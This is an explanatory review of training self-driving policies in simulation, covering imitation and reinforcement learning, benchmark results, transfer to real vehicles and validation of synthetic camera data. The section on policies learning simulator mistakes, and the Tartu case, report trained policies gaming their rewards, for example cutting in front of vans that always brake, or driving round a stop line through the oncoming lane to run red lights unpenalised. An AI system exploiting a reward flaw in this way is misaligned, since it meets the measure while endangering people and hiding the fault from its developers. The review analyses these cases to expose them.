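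In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deal with the image problem by discarding simulated drives that stray too far from the recording. They bend and rotate the paths proposed by an existing planner, simulate the results in HUGSIM, and train an add-on that corrects the planner and estimates how each possible path will turn out. The add-on raises the HUGSIM driving score of the planner UniAD from 19.4 to 66.4. HUGSIM also generated the training data, so part of this gain may be adaptation to HUGSIM. However, the distance limit also removes the hard swerves that a policy most needs to practise.

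Training can also start without images, which takes less computation. *DriveZero* turns 922,703 recorded scenes into lists of objects and uses them to train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, with nearly 200,000 simulated worlds running in parallel. A camera-based planner then learns to copy the teacher's paths. Because the teacher may drive differently from the recorded car, a vehicle that enters the recording partway through can appear on top of the teacher's car. *DriveZero* therefore adds such a vehicle only if the teacher's car is within 5 metres of its recorded position and about 20 degrees of its recorded heading, and the new vehicle would not hit anything.

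Driving policies can also be trained inside world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes an end-to-end policy trained this way, which receives a reward with each new segment of the simulated drive. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls for better measures of a world model's uncertainty, to detect during training when the simulated drive no longer matches reality.

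### When a policy learns the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns reward, and some of the behaviour it finds may work only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a policy is being trained to join a lane. It earns 10 points for merging at once in front of a van and 8 for waiting for the next gap, and it loses 200 for a collision. Because the simulated van always brakes in time, cutting in always earns 10 points, and the policy learns to do it.

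Suppose one van driver in fifty on a real street brakes too late. Cutting in now earns an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 points, and waiting would have been better. The training program worked correctly and found the best behaviour for a world where every driver is alert. More training in the same simulator would only strengthen the habit.

A simulator flaw that raises the policy's score is worse than an ordinary simulator error because training reinforces behavior that exploits it. A flaw that affects one random drive in ten thousand may end up affecting most drives once the policy has learned to exploit it. The flaw is also easier to miss because people tend to investigate low scores, not high ones.

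Developers can remove some of these opportunities during training by giving the simulated drivers varied reaction times, discarding practice drives where the simulator is unreliable, and reviewing the highest-scoring drives as carefully as the crashes. The most useful safeguard is to test the policy in a simulator that was not used to train it. If vans in that simulator sometimes brake late, a policy that has learned to cut in front of them will collide with them repeatedly.

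The second simulator's errors have to differ from the first's, though. *DriveZero*'s teacher practised mostly among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each car keep a safe distance from the one in front. The same formula drives the other cars in the main benchmark's reactive tests. When the developers let copies of the policy drive some of the other cars during training, the benchmark score barely changed. They say this is because the benchmark gives no credit for handling more natural interactions, and they use the version trained among its own copies for real-world deployment anyway. They may well be right, but they could not have learned this from the benchmark score.

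### Gigapixel: learning among boxes

Rowe and colleagues tested how little realism a training simulator needs. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, lane lines as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It renders about a thousand times as fast as HUGSIM.

In the first of three training stages, a small teacher network learns to drive by self-play, in which copies of it control all the vehicles. It receives exact positions instead of images and practises for 25 billion steps in 335,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recordings of real driving.

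A camera-based student then drives in the box world. At each position the student reaches, the teacher computes the action it would take, and the student learns to match that action. This method, called dataset aggregation or DAgger, gives the student corrections for the mistakes it makes. In a smaller trial, it reached the same score as direct reinforcement learning from images in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

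In the last stage, the student is trained to work with real photographs. Rowe and colleagues pair each photograph with a box drawing of the same moment, and train the image-processing part of the network to produce the same internal features from the photograph as from the drawing. They keep the planning part frozen. This form of domain adaptation requires a lot of extra information, because making each drawing requires knowing where every object was.

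| Planner | HUGSIM, human driving | HUGSIM, Gigapixel | NAVSIM-v2, human driving | NAVSIM-v2, Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, chooses among 64 paths | 35.7 | 38.5 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| DrivoR-Reg, proposes one path | 20.7 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 29.5 |

Gigapixel training beats copying human drivers in all four comparisons. The simpler planner's 12.5-point gain on HUGSIM is convincing, but the stronger planner's 2.8-point gain is less so, because *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncertainty of a single HUGSIM evaluation at about 3 points either way. Without the step in the last stage of training that matches internal features, the simpler planner's HUGSIM score falls from 33.2 to 18.5, below the version that copied humans.

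In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the human-trained DrivoR scored 32.5 and the Gigapixel version scored 21.6. Rowe and colleagues looked at the drives and found that the human-trained version tends to go fast and outrun the attacking cars, while the Gigapixel version yields and gets stuck. Across the whole test, the human-trained version's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 metres a second, against 1.95 for the Gigapixel version. DrivoR did not learn this behaviour from HUGSIM, so it was not exploiting its training simulator, but a policy trained on HUGSIM's score could learn to exploit the advantage of speed in these scenes.

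Rowe and colleagues tested the policy only in Gigapixel and on two benchmarks that use real recordings, HUGSIM and NAVSIM-v2, not in a car. HUGSIM is the more independent check because NAVSIM-v2 comes from the same nuPlan recordings as the training scenes. A simulated world made of boxes contains no debris, rain or glare, so a policy can't learn to handle them there.

### Lao Siji: practising in one simulator, testing in others

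Gao and colleagues started from Openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that already works on real roads. It keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead while a human supervises, but it cannot turn at junctions. Their modified version, Lao Siji, takes a route as an extra input. They left the image-processing network unchanged and trained about 5% of the parameters.

The policy practiced in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator of reconstructed scenes. Over five rounds, it drove until it made a serious error, and a program with access to the map calculated how the policy could have returned to its route within two or three seconds. The policy then learned these recovery paths. This is DAgger again, with no reward to exploit. Gao and colleagues also never gave the policy a target that required it to slow down, partly because the other road users in AlpaSim replay their recorded movements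 and don't react.

They tested each version in 433 AlpaSim scenes that were not in the training set. The average score, out of 1, rose from 0.377 for the original openpilot to 0.766 after training on human recordings, and to 0.907 after practice in the simulator. The scenes that scored zero show what the policy learned:

| Reason for a zero score | Original openpilot | After human recordings | After simulator practice |
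|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road or the route | 132 | 56 | 16 |
| Front collision, at fault | 38 | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 77 | 20 | 4 |

Training in the simulator taught the policy to steer but did not change its number of front collisions. Openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead, combined with a hand-written speed rule, keeps the policy from hitting more cars. When Gao and colleagues removed that rule, front collisions rose from 15 to 76.

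The policy also improved in simulators where it had not practised. On HUGSIM, its score rose from 18.2 to 46.0 out of 100, level with the two best competitors. On Odyssey, a benchmark with longer routes, it rose from 11.2 to 49.4. The HUGSIM result is good evidence that the policy learned more than AlpaSim's quirks. The Odyssey result is weaker evidence, because 68 of the benchmark's 100 routes come from recordings that also appear in the training data, and the version used here also replays traffic that doesn't react.

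AlpaSim's scoring would be a poor reward for reinforcement learning as it stands, because it ignores traffic lights and penalises slow progress. Gao and colleagues tried making the car stop exactly where the human driver had stopped, for exactly as long, and found no measurable benefit. A car that set off slightly late could be hit from behind by a recorded vehicle that could not react to it. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the human's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The pressure to keep moving may have contributed, but Gao and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They report no road test of the modified policy.

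### Policies that have driven full-size cars

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, found that the overwhelming majority of studies test policies only in simulation. A few recent projects have put a policy in a real vehicle.

*MILER* (2026) has the clearest result. Its policy trained for more than two million simulated episodes, using a simplified description of the surroundings in place of raw sensor data. It then drove two vehicles around a 3-kilometre test track with hairpins, obstacles, gravel and tall grass. Each vehicle completed three laps in a row without human intervention, although training had used the wheelbase of only one of them. By the rule used earlier for fatalities, 18 kilometres without any interventions rules out a rate worse than about one intervention every 6 kilometres, at 95% confidence.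 Even that bound is optimistic, because the six laps were all on the same track and so weren't independent tests.

Huang and colleagues put their CARLA policy in a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, after about 30 minutes of calibration and with no real-world training data. The van followed another car, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs. They call this a proof of concept, which seems right because the policy completed only 27% of its routes in simulation.

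Another approach separates the policy from the real car's physics. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes transferring a learned policy to a real vehicle through a virtual one, with a control method that keeps the two vehicles closely aligned. The deviations stayed small without further training, but higher speeds and off-road driving remain future work. This approach does not address differences between simulated and real sensor data.

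On a race track, the main difficulty is the car's physics. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) combines simulated driving with data from a full-size race car on an oval. The real data began with 11 minutes of set manoeuvres and grew with each outing. The car failed less often as the data accumulated, but it still had to fail on a real, empty track to improve, which would be too dangerous on a city street.

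*Closing Sim2Real Gaps* (Arango, Gutiérrez-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between simulation and the road. A real car drives on a proving ground while its software responds to virtual obstacles, which tests the real tyres and brakes without putting pedestrians at risk. At each stage, engineers adjust both the simulator and the driving software until simulation and reality agree more closely. The paper reports this for a single urban scenario. Settings tuned to that scenario could still be wrong at another junction, so the agreement needs checking somewhere new.

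The commercial evidence covers far more driving but is less detailed. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the openpilot project, trains a steering policy in two kinds of simulator built from real driving, one of them a world model, and reports that such policies work in a driver-assistance product. The policy controls only the steering, and a human driver is there to catch its mistakes. XPeng has also trained a policy inside its world model. *X-World 1.6* mentions that the company's road testers noticed that the car drove better, but gives no quantitative road results.

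## Can a system taught by humans drive better than its teachers?

A common doubt about trained driving systems is that they can't learn more than their human teachers know. The strongest form of this argument is about information. A recorded drive shows what one person did in one situation, so a collection of recordings contains nothing about situations that none of the drivers met. Where the drivers handled a situation badly, the recordings contain the wrong answer. Collecting more recordings may not help, because a million drives by people who have never come across a flooded underpass contain no more information about flooded underpasses than one such drive does.

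This is largely right about recordings, but human knowledge gets into a driving system in several other ways:

| What people supply | Example | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Driving examples | Recordings of people overtaking cyclists | The policy copies a bad habit |
| Labels | Marking a shape in an image as a cyclist | The system misreads the scene |
| Rewards | Points for progress, a penalty for a collision | The policy pursues the wrong thing |
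| Rules | A hand-written limit on speed behind another car | The rule overrides a better choice |
| Choice of scenarios | The streets, traffic and weather to practise in | The policy never practises something it needs |

Several recent policies learned to drive without any examples of human driving, though people still had to choose their rewards and practice scenes.

### What copying can cost

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions that human drivers took in recorded situations. For each recorded moment, training adjusts the policy to make the driver's action more likely. A mistake can put the car in a situation that is rare in the recordings, so one error tends to lead to another.

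Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Take a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second, so that the number of steps, T, is 600. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action once in every 1,000 steps as long as it stays where the human drivers went, and count each badly driven step as a cost of 1. The policy makes an average of 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 mistakes per drive. In the worst case, a mistake takes the car somewhere from which it never recovers, and can spoil up to 600 steps. The bound multiplies the two:

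worst-case cost of behaviour cloning = T² × error rate = 600 × 600 × 0.001 = 360 steps

This bound is a loose upper limit, because a mistake halfway through a drive can only spoil the second half. Even if the system never recovered from a mistake, an average of about 149 of the 600 steps would be spoiled. But the bound does capture how the problem grows, since doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the number of spoiled steps.

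In DAgger, a teacher corrects the policy's own drives. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it by teaching a program to steer in a kart-racing video game. If the policy can recover from a mistake within one step, the worst-case loss falls to T × error rate, which here is 0.6 steps. On a road, a car that drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back, but no teacher can rescue a car that has already pulled out in front of a lorry. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra point out that when mistakes are that serious, DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

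Foster and colleagues also argue that researchers had been too pessimistic about cloning. Their version trains with the logarithmic loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the teacher's action. The penalty is about 0.1 if the policy gave that action a probability of 90%, and 6.9 if it gave it 0.1%. The sum of these penalties over a drive measures how probable the policy makes the drive as a whole. They prove that with this loss, the worst-case gap between the policy's performance and the teacher's grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does at its best, provided that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy applies one rule throughout. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as the task got longer.

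Human drivers don't fit these conditions well. The same person may take a gap one day and wait the next, and Foster and colleagues show that when a teacher varies like this, the error can still grow with the square of T. Their main results also assume that the policy can be set to reproduce the teacher exactly, which is impossible if the driver was reacting to something the car's sensors missed.

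The best comparison for driving itself comes from Rowe and colleagues, who trained their simpler planner in three ways and kept the rest of the set-up unchanged. It scored 18.6 on HUGSIM after behaviour cloning, 30.1 after DAgger with one learning car in each scene, and 33.2 when copies of the learner drove all the cars. In their box world, cloning stopped improving after about 100 million steps. Practising on its own mistakes therefore seems to matter for a driving system, though these results don't show how well the best possible version of cloning would do.

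All of these bounds limit how far a policy can fall behind its teacher. They leave open whether it can get ahead.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

The nearest thing to a proof that a system can't do better than its human teachers is in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). If a model imitates a group of experts perfectly, choosing each action as often as they do, its performance is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

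The same paper suggests a solution, which is to stop imitating the variety in the experts' choices. Suppose 100 drivers reach an awkward junction. Seventy choose the right gap, and the other 30 make different mistakes: ten pull out too early, ten wait far too long and ten end up in the wrong lane. A perfect imitator gets it right 70% of the time. A model that always picks the most common choice gets it right every time, although no driver in the group may be that reliable. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a trained model favours its most probable choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it learned, and close to zero it nearly always picks the most probable one.

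Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and gave the models only the text of the games, without the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not exceed its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote cancels out fewer of them, and they did find less variety in the stronger players' moves. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the low temperature avoided a blunder.

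This is an older result on small models, but it refutes the claim that a pupil can never beat its teachers. It helps less with driving, because many bad driving habits are common and voting makes shared mistakes more frequent. If 60 drivers in 100 roll through a stop sign, a perfect imitator does so 60% of the time, and a model that takes the most common choice does so every time. Voting also helps least in rare situations, where there are few drivers to vote. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, with no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have found.

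The follow-up paper *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing noise from two other ways a model can outperform its teachers, called skill selection and skill generalization. As an example of skill selection, if one teacher is good on ice and another in city traffic, a policy that learns ice driving from the first and city driving from the second could be a better all-round driver than either. The paper studies these effects with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, so its results don't measure how much a driving policy would gain.

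### Keeping only the best drives

A developer can grade the recordings and train only on the good ones instead of relying on a vote. If ten people drive through the same roundabout and the policy learns from the best two, it should do better than the average driver. If different people are best at different junctions, it may drive better than any of them.

A good drive is hard to tell from a lucky one. If overtaking on a blind bend ends in a crash once in 1,000 attempts, a filter that discards drives with a crash removes one of those attempts and keeps the other 999. To remove those as well, the developer has to penalise the manoeuvre itself, which requires already knowing that it is dangerous.

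The nearest published example is SimScale, whose designers selected simulated paths that score well on NAVSIM-v2. Rowe and colleagues report that, in the part of the test that starts from displaced positions, adding SimScale raised the DrivoR planner's score for avoiding collisions from 90.2 to 92.3 but lowered one of its two comfort scores from 76.2 to 44.7. The selection favoured avoiding collisions over comfort, which counts for less in the overall score. Since SimScale's paths come from simulation, these results are only indirect evidence about filtering human drives.

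Developers can also select recordings by difficulty. Lu, Fu and colleagues, mostly at Waymo, did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) with over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. They ranked ten-second scenes by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. Behaviour cloning on all the scenes produced a policy that hit something or left the road in 4.35% of ordinary test scenes. Cloning on only the hardest tenth lowered this to 3.64%, but cloning on only the hardest hundredth raised it to 6.85%. The policy learns most of its ordinary driving from the easier scenes, so discarding them can make it worse.

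### Adding rewards to human examples

Lu and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a policy learns from rewards as well as examples. The training program maximises the sum of two quantities:

total reward + λ × (log-probability that the policy gives to the human drivers' actions)

The number λ sets how much the human examples count. The reward is a penalty that begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and grows as the distance shrinks. The policy has plenty of human examples to follow in ordinary scenes but few in unusual ones, where the penalty has more influence on what it learns.

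They compared this with behaviour cloning, with rewards alone, and with closed-loop imitation, in which the policy drives in the simulator and training makes its drives resemble human ones. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth of the scenes:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
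| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Human examples and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method fails 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than cloning. Under the strong form of the claim, copying should do worst on these scenes, and the reward supplies what the examples lack. But over all the scenes, closed-loop imitation does slightly better. The combined policy also covers less distance, which probably makes some of its scenes easier to complete without failing. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety.

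The other road users replayed their recorded movements, which probably made the combined policy look worse than it is. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of its failures, and 15 were collisions in which a recorded vehicle ran into the policy's car. The table is good evidence that rewards improve a policy beyond plain copying. But it compares trained policies only with each other, so it doesn't show that the policy drives better than the people in the recordings. The result also dates from 2022, before researchers had tried training on rewards alone at close to the present scale.

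### Learning with no human examples

The most direct test of the claim is to remove the human driver from training. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called Gigaflow. Copies of a single policy control up to 150 road users in each simulated world, including cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user earns reward for reaching a series of destinations and for keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights, missing stop signs and accelerating harshly.

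The weights on these rewards vary randomly between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow of traffic. A policy receives its own weights but not those of other road users, so it has to learn to cope with drivers of every kind. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. It used altered versions of eight maps that together contain only 136 kilometres of road.

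The trained policy beat the best specialised systems of the time on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. Two of these benchmarks use scenes recorded from real traffic. The policy also learned behaviours that nobody had scripted, such as taking turns to merge at a bottleneck and driving round the block when traffic made it hard to turn round in the road.

A policy can learn to drive well in simulation without copying human drivers, but whether it drives better than people is harder to establish. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) compares Gigaflow's Waymax collision rate of 0.43% with 0.61% for the recorded human drives. But Waymax scenes last only about ten seconds, so people who collided in 0.61% of them would crash roughly every half hour. Most of those collisions must come from the test itself,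 for example from errors in the recorded positions or from simulated cars driving into a replayed human who can't get out of the way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of their own policy's collisions and judged that it could have avoided only five. With that much noise in the measure, the difference between 0.43% and 0.61% doesn't show which is the better driver.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report over 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, against about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison isn't fair, because the simulated traffic was made up entirely of copies of the policy, all set to put safety first, with less random disturbance than in training. The researchers accept that all their work was in simulation and mostly left out perception, and that nobody can make claims about the physical world until such a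 policy has been transferred to it.

Test results depend heavily on how the surrounding traffic drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. The planners had almost no at-fault collisions among cars like themselves but did worse among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and more training did not close the gap. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied weights with avoiding this problem. Scale may also matter less than it appears from the headline numbers. *CaRL* (2025) scored 93.1 on nuPlan, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8, using simple rewards, no self-play and a thousandth as much simulated experience.

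A policy trained only alongside copies of itself may learn driving customs that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. Sisask and colleagues found an example when they set up 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another came from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, which a human driver on the side road would not expect. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, only one scene came out differently.

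A little human driving might correct this, and it can also help when practice is limited. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured how often trained systems caused collisions when driving among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. With 100 practice maps, the at-fault collision rate was 28.9% for self-play alone and 16.8% with 30 minutes of human driving added. Oddly, three hours of human driving helped less, giving a rate of 21.8%. Adding maps reduced collisions more than adding human driving did. With 1,000 maps and no human driving, the rate was 5.8%.

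### Sensors and reaction time

An automated car also has some advantages over its teachers that it doesn't have to learn. Its cameras and lidar can cover every direction at once, lidar works in the dark, and the computer doesn't get tired or look at a phone. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, and the car needs half a second, the car begins to brake 11 metres sooner at 25 miles an hour. A driver with that extra second would crash less often than one with identical judgement but slower reactions.

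Behaviour cloning can lose this advantage, because the policy learns the driver's delay along with the decision to brake. In the recording, a pedestrian steps out and the driver does nothing for a second and a half, then brakes. The policy detects the pedestrian straight away, but it is trained to copy the driver and carry on driving during that time. Training with a reward for keeping clear of the pedestrian instead encourages the policy to brake at once.

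The advantage also depends on the sensors being good enough. A person who can barely make out a shape by the road may still use the street, the time of day and a ball on the pavement to guess that it is a child on a bicycle. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies with perfect knowledge of every vehicle's position, and they list hidden objects and detection errors among the obstacles to using the policies in a real car. Only crash records can show whether the machine is the better driver on balance.

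### How the limit moves to rewards, simulators and tests

All of these ways to surpass the teacher still depend on people. Someone has to define the grade a filter uses, write the reward, and build the world in which self-play takes place. *SHRED* (2026), one of the newest projects to train without demonstrations, still specifies separate rewards, physical behaviour and goals for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. *TerraZero* (2026) describes hand-crafted scenarios as "inevitably incomplete" and presents self-play as a way to get harder practice without designing it by hand, since the other cars improve along with the policy. Self-play therefore reduces how much of the traffic has to be designed, but a designer still chooses the types of object and the rules of the simulated world.

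Sisask and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens when a designer gets these wrong. They want to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained policies in a simulated version of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and did worse on most measures. The larger problems, though, had little to do with driving skill.

The reward subtracted points for crossing a coloured stop line at a red light, but in the simulator the line ran across only the lane entering the junction. Some of the cars learned to go round the line through the oncoming lane and run the red light without a penalty. The researchers watched 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. In most of the others, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red and was still in the junction afterwards, which CARLA counts as a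 violation but their own simulator did not.

At stop signs, the policy usually stopped only if another car was coming. The city map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the researchers did not reward stopping. Of 117 violations they watched, 62% happened with nobody to give way to, but 14% were dangerous.

Training penalized the policy for collisions but did not reward courtesy, so it is unsurprising that the policy often did not stop for pedestrians. It stopped for only 39% of the people waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove behind them in 71% of cases, stopped in 14%, and drove in front of them in the remaining 15%.

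In the first two cases, CARLA exposed the problem because people other than the researchers had written its rules. A test built on the researchers' own stop lines would have recorded no violation when a car drove round one. An outside test could also have missed the problem. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations and strongly rewards progress, so a car that drove round the line might have gained points there.

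The same blind spot can therefore affect the reward, the simulator and the test. If nobody on a development team thinks of fire hoses, the simulator will contain none, the reward will not penalize driving over one, and the test set will not include a street with a hose across it. The policy can then get full marks, and the team may not discover the problem until a real car drives over a hose that firefighters are using.

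Having separate people write the three parts would help if they think differently. As a rough illustration, suppose each person overlooks 10% of the kinds of situation that matter. If their oversights are independent, all three will miss the same situation in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all work from one list, they will all miss the same 10%. Real teams fall somewhere in between, because they tend to read the same accident reports and use the same public benchmarks.

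Developers find many of their own mistakes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies and watched videos of the remaining crashes. They found coding errors, as well as gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide, where the simulator counted cars as having left the road. They note that once a policy crashes rarely enough, such bugs account for most of the remaining failures. But because this method starts from failures, it would take much longer to find a bug that lets a car avoid a penalty.

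### Skill and unstated knowledge

The original claim conflates driving more skilfully than the teachers with knowing about things the teachers never specified.

A system can clearly become better than its human teachers in principle. The chess models beat the players they learned from, and Gigaflow's policy learned to drive in traffic with no driver to copy. A training program that has a goal and a world to practise in can find ways to reach the goal that nobody wrote down. But these experiments don't show that a driving policy has become better than careful human drivers, because none of them makes a fair comparison with people on the road.

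Practice in a simulator can't teach a policy about things the simulator leaves out. A policy could drive another billion kilometres in a world without fire hoses and learn nothing about them. It may still do the right thing when it meets one, perhaps because it stops for any unfamiliar object. But we can't tell from its simulator score whether that would be luck or good design, or how often it will happen.

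Human drivers know a great deal that no designer has specified, and recordings of their driving capture some of it. For example, people slow down when a ball rolls into the street, and they mostly wait or turn round when there is a hose across the road. Lu and colleagues gave their policy no reward for obeying traffic rules, yet it largely followed them because the people in the recordings did. Sisask and colleagues trained without human driving but now suggest adding some. They can't write a reward for giving way properly at a line because they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car did so, but a policy could learn this from recordings of drivers without a formula.

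The drawback is that the policy also inherits the drivers' habits. *TerraZero* objects that using human data to keep self-play policies humanlike ties them to the recorded behaviour and stops them from exploring further. A developer can reduce this problem by using examples to teach customs, such as who goes first at a junction, and rewards to discourage collisions, but someone still has to decide which situations call for examples and which for rewards.

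The remaining source of knowledge is the road, where things happen that neither the drivers nor the designers thought of. If a test car encounters a fire hose on the road, it can send back a recording, and engineers can add fire hoses to the simulator, the reward and the tests. The policy can then practise until it handles them better than any human driver, but the first car to encounter one has to manage without that practice.

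## How is synthetic data checked against real driving?

If engineers add fire hoses to a simulator, the policy will train on simulated camera images and lidar readings of a hose, among simulated drivers who react to it. Engineers call these simulated images, readings and reactions synthetic data. Before they rely on the data, they can compare the images and readings with those from real sensors, and the simulated drivers' behaviour with that of real drivers.

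### Comparing whole sets of images

The broadest check on camera data compares a large set of synthetic images with a large set of real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this with Inception, a neural network that learned to classify everyday photographs. Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, or features, which respond to things like textures and shapes. A program then calculates the average of each feature over each set, and how much the features vary. The FID adds the squared distance between the two sets of averages to a second term, which measures the difference in variation:

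FID = |μ_real − μ_synthetic|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_synthetic − 2(Σ_real Σ_synthetic)^½)

Here μ is the list of feature averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score zero.

When the features vary independently of one another, the formula simplifies to a sum in which each feature contributes the squared difference in its average plus the squared difference in its standard deviation. Suppose a simulator gives every image a slight blue tint, which shifts the average of one feature by 0.1 and so adds 0.01 to the FID. Suppose it also leaves out half the pedestrians, and that another feature equals 1 when an image contains a pedestrian and 0 when it doesn't. If pedestrians appear in 1% of the real images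 and 0.5% of the synthetic ones, the averages differ by 0.005 and the standard deviations by 0.029, which adds less than 0.001 to the FID, about a twelfth as much as the harmless tint.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) notes that FID has little sensitivity to individual examples because it reduces a whole dataset to a single mean and covariance.

The corresponding measure for video generated by a world model, such as NVIDIA's OmniDreams, is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). It uses the same formula, but the features come from a network that processes short clips, so the score gets worse if objects flicker or jump between frames. A pedestrian who walks behind a van and never reappears may have little effect on the score, because the remaining footage shows an ordinary street with a van in it.

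Neither measure requires a synthetic image to have a real counterpart, so engineers can apply both to invented scenes. The results are hard to interpret, however. Tornado scenes should differ from ordinary traffic, and engineers cannot tell from the score whether it reflects that difference or poor rendering.

### The same detector on a real frame and its copy

A more relevant check is to run the car's own perception network on a real camera frame and on a synthetic copy of the same moment, then compare the objects it detects in each.

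Take the pedestrian stepping out from behind a delivery van. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, she might fill an area 20 pixels wide and 60 high, which is less than 0.06% of the picture. The synthetic copy has the right street, the right light and a pedestrian in the right place, and a person looking at the two images would call it an excellent match. But the renderer has slightly blurred the edge between her coat and the van. The network gives each object a confidence between 0 and 1, and passes on to the planner only objects that score above 0.5:

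| Object | Confidence, real frame | Confidence, synthetic copy | Passed to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.98 | 0.97 | In both |
| Oncoming car | 0.95 | 0.96 | In both |
| Half-hidden pedestrian | 0.62 | 0.41 | Only in the real frame |

The real car's planner receives a detected pedestrian, while the simulated car's planner receives an empty gap. This probably makes no difference if it lasts for a single frame, but if it lasts for half a second, the simulated car starts to brake half a second late. The result is a false alarm, because the simulated car may hit a pedestrian whom the real car would have avoided. If the renderer instead draws the pedestrian's edge too sharply, the simulated car brakes for somebody the real network would have missed.

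This test measures whether the network gives the same output for the synthetic copy as for the real frame, not whether that output is correct. If the network misses the pedestrian in both images, the copy passes the test, and the engineers have found a fault in the network.

An overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on the cases that matter. Suppose the frames contain 5,000 objects and the results agree on 4,900 of them, or 98%. If the frames include 100 half-hidden pedestrians and the results disagree on 40 of them, the agreement for those pedestrians is 60%. Engineers therefore need separate figures for the kinds of object that are hard to detect, which are usually the kinds with the fewest examples.

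The same approach works for later stages of the driving system, as in *Beyond the Benchmark*, which compares a planner's decisions. But every version of the test needs a real frame to copy, so Waymo's generated elephant can't be tested this way until a Waymo car has recorded a real one.

### Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

The third test checks whether training on synthetic data helps a network handle the real world. Engineers train one copy of a detector on real images and another on synthetic ones, then test both on new real images. Suppose the first finds 90 of 100 pedestrians and the second finds 78. The synthetic images evidently contain most, but not all, of what the detector needs. If a third copy, trained on both sets, finds 93, the synthetic images are still useful, perhaps because they include poses or lighting that the real set lacks.

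Unlike FID, this test measures practical performance, such as how many real pedestrians a system detects. It also needs no matched pairs. It is the most relevant of the three tests for a developer who wants to use synthetic data for training.

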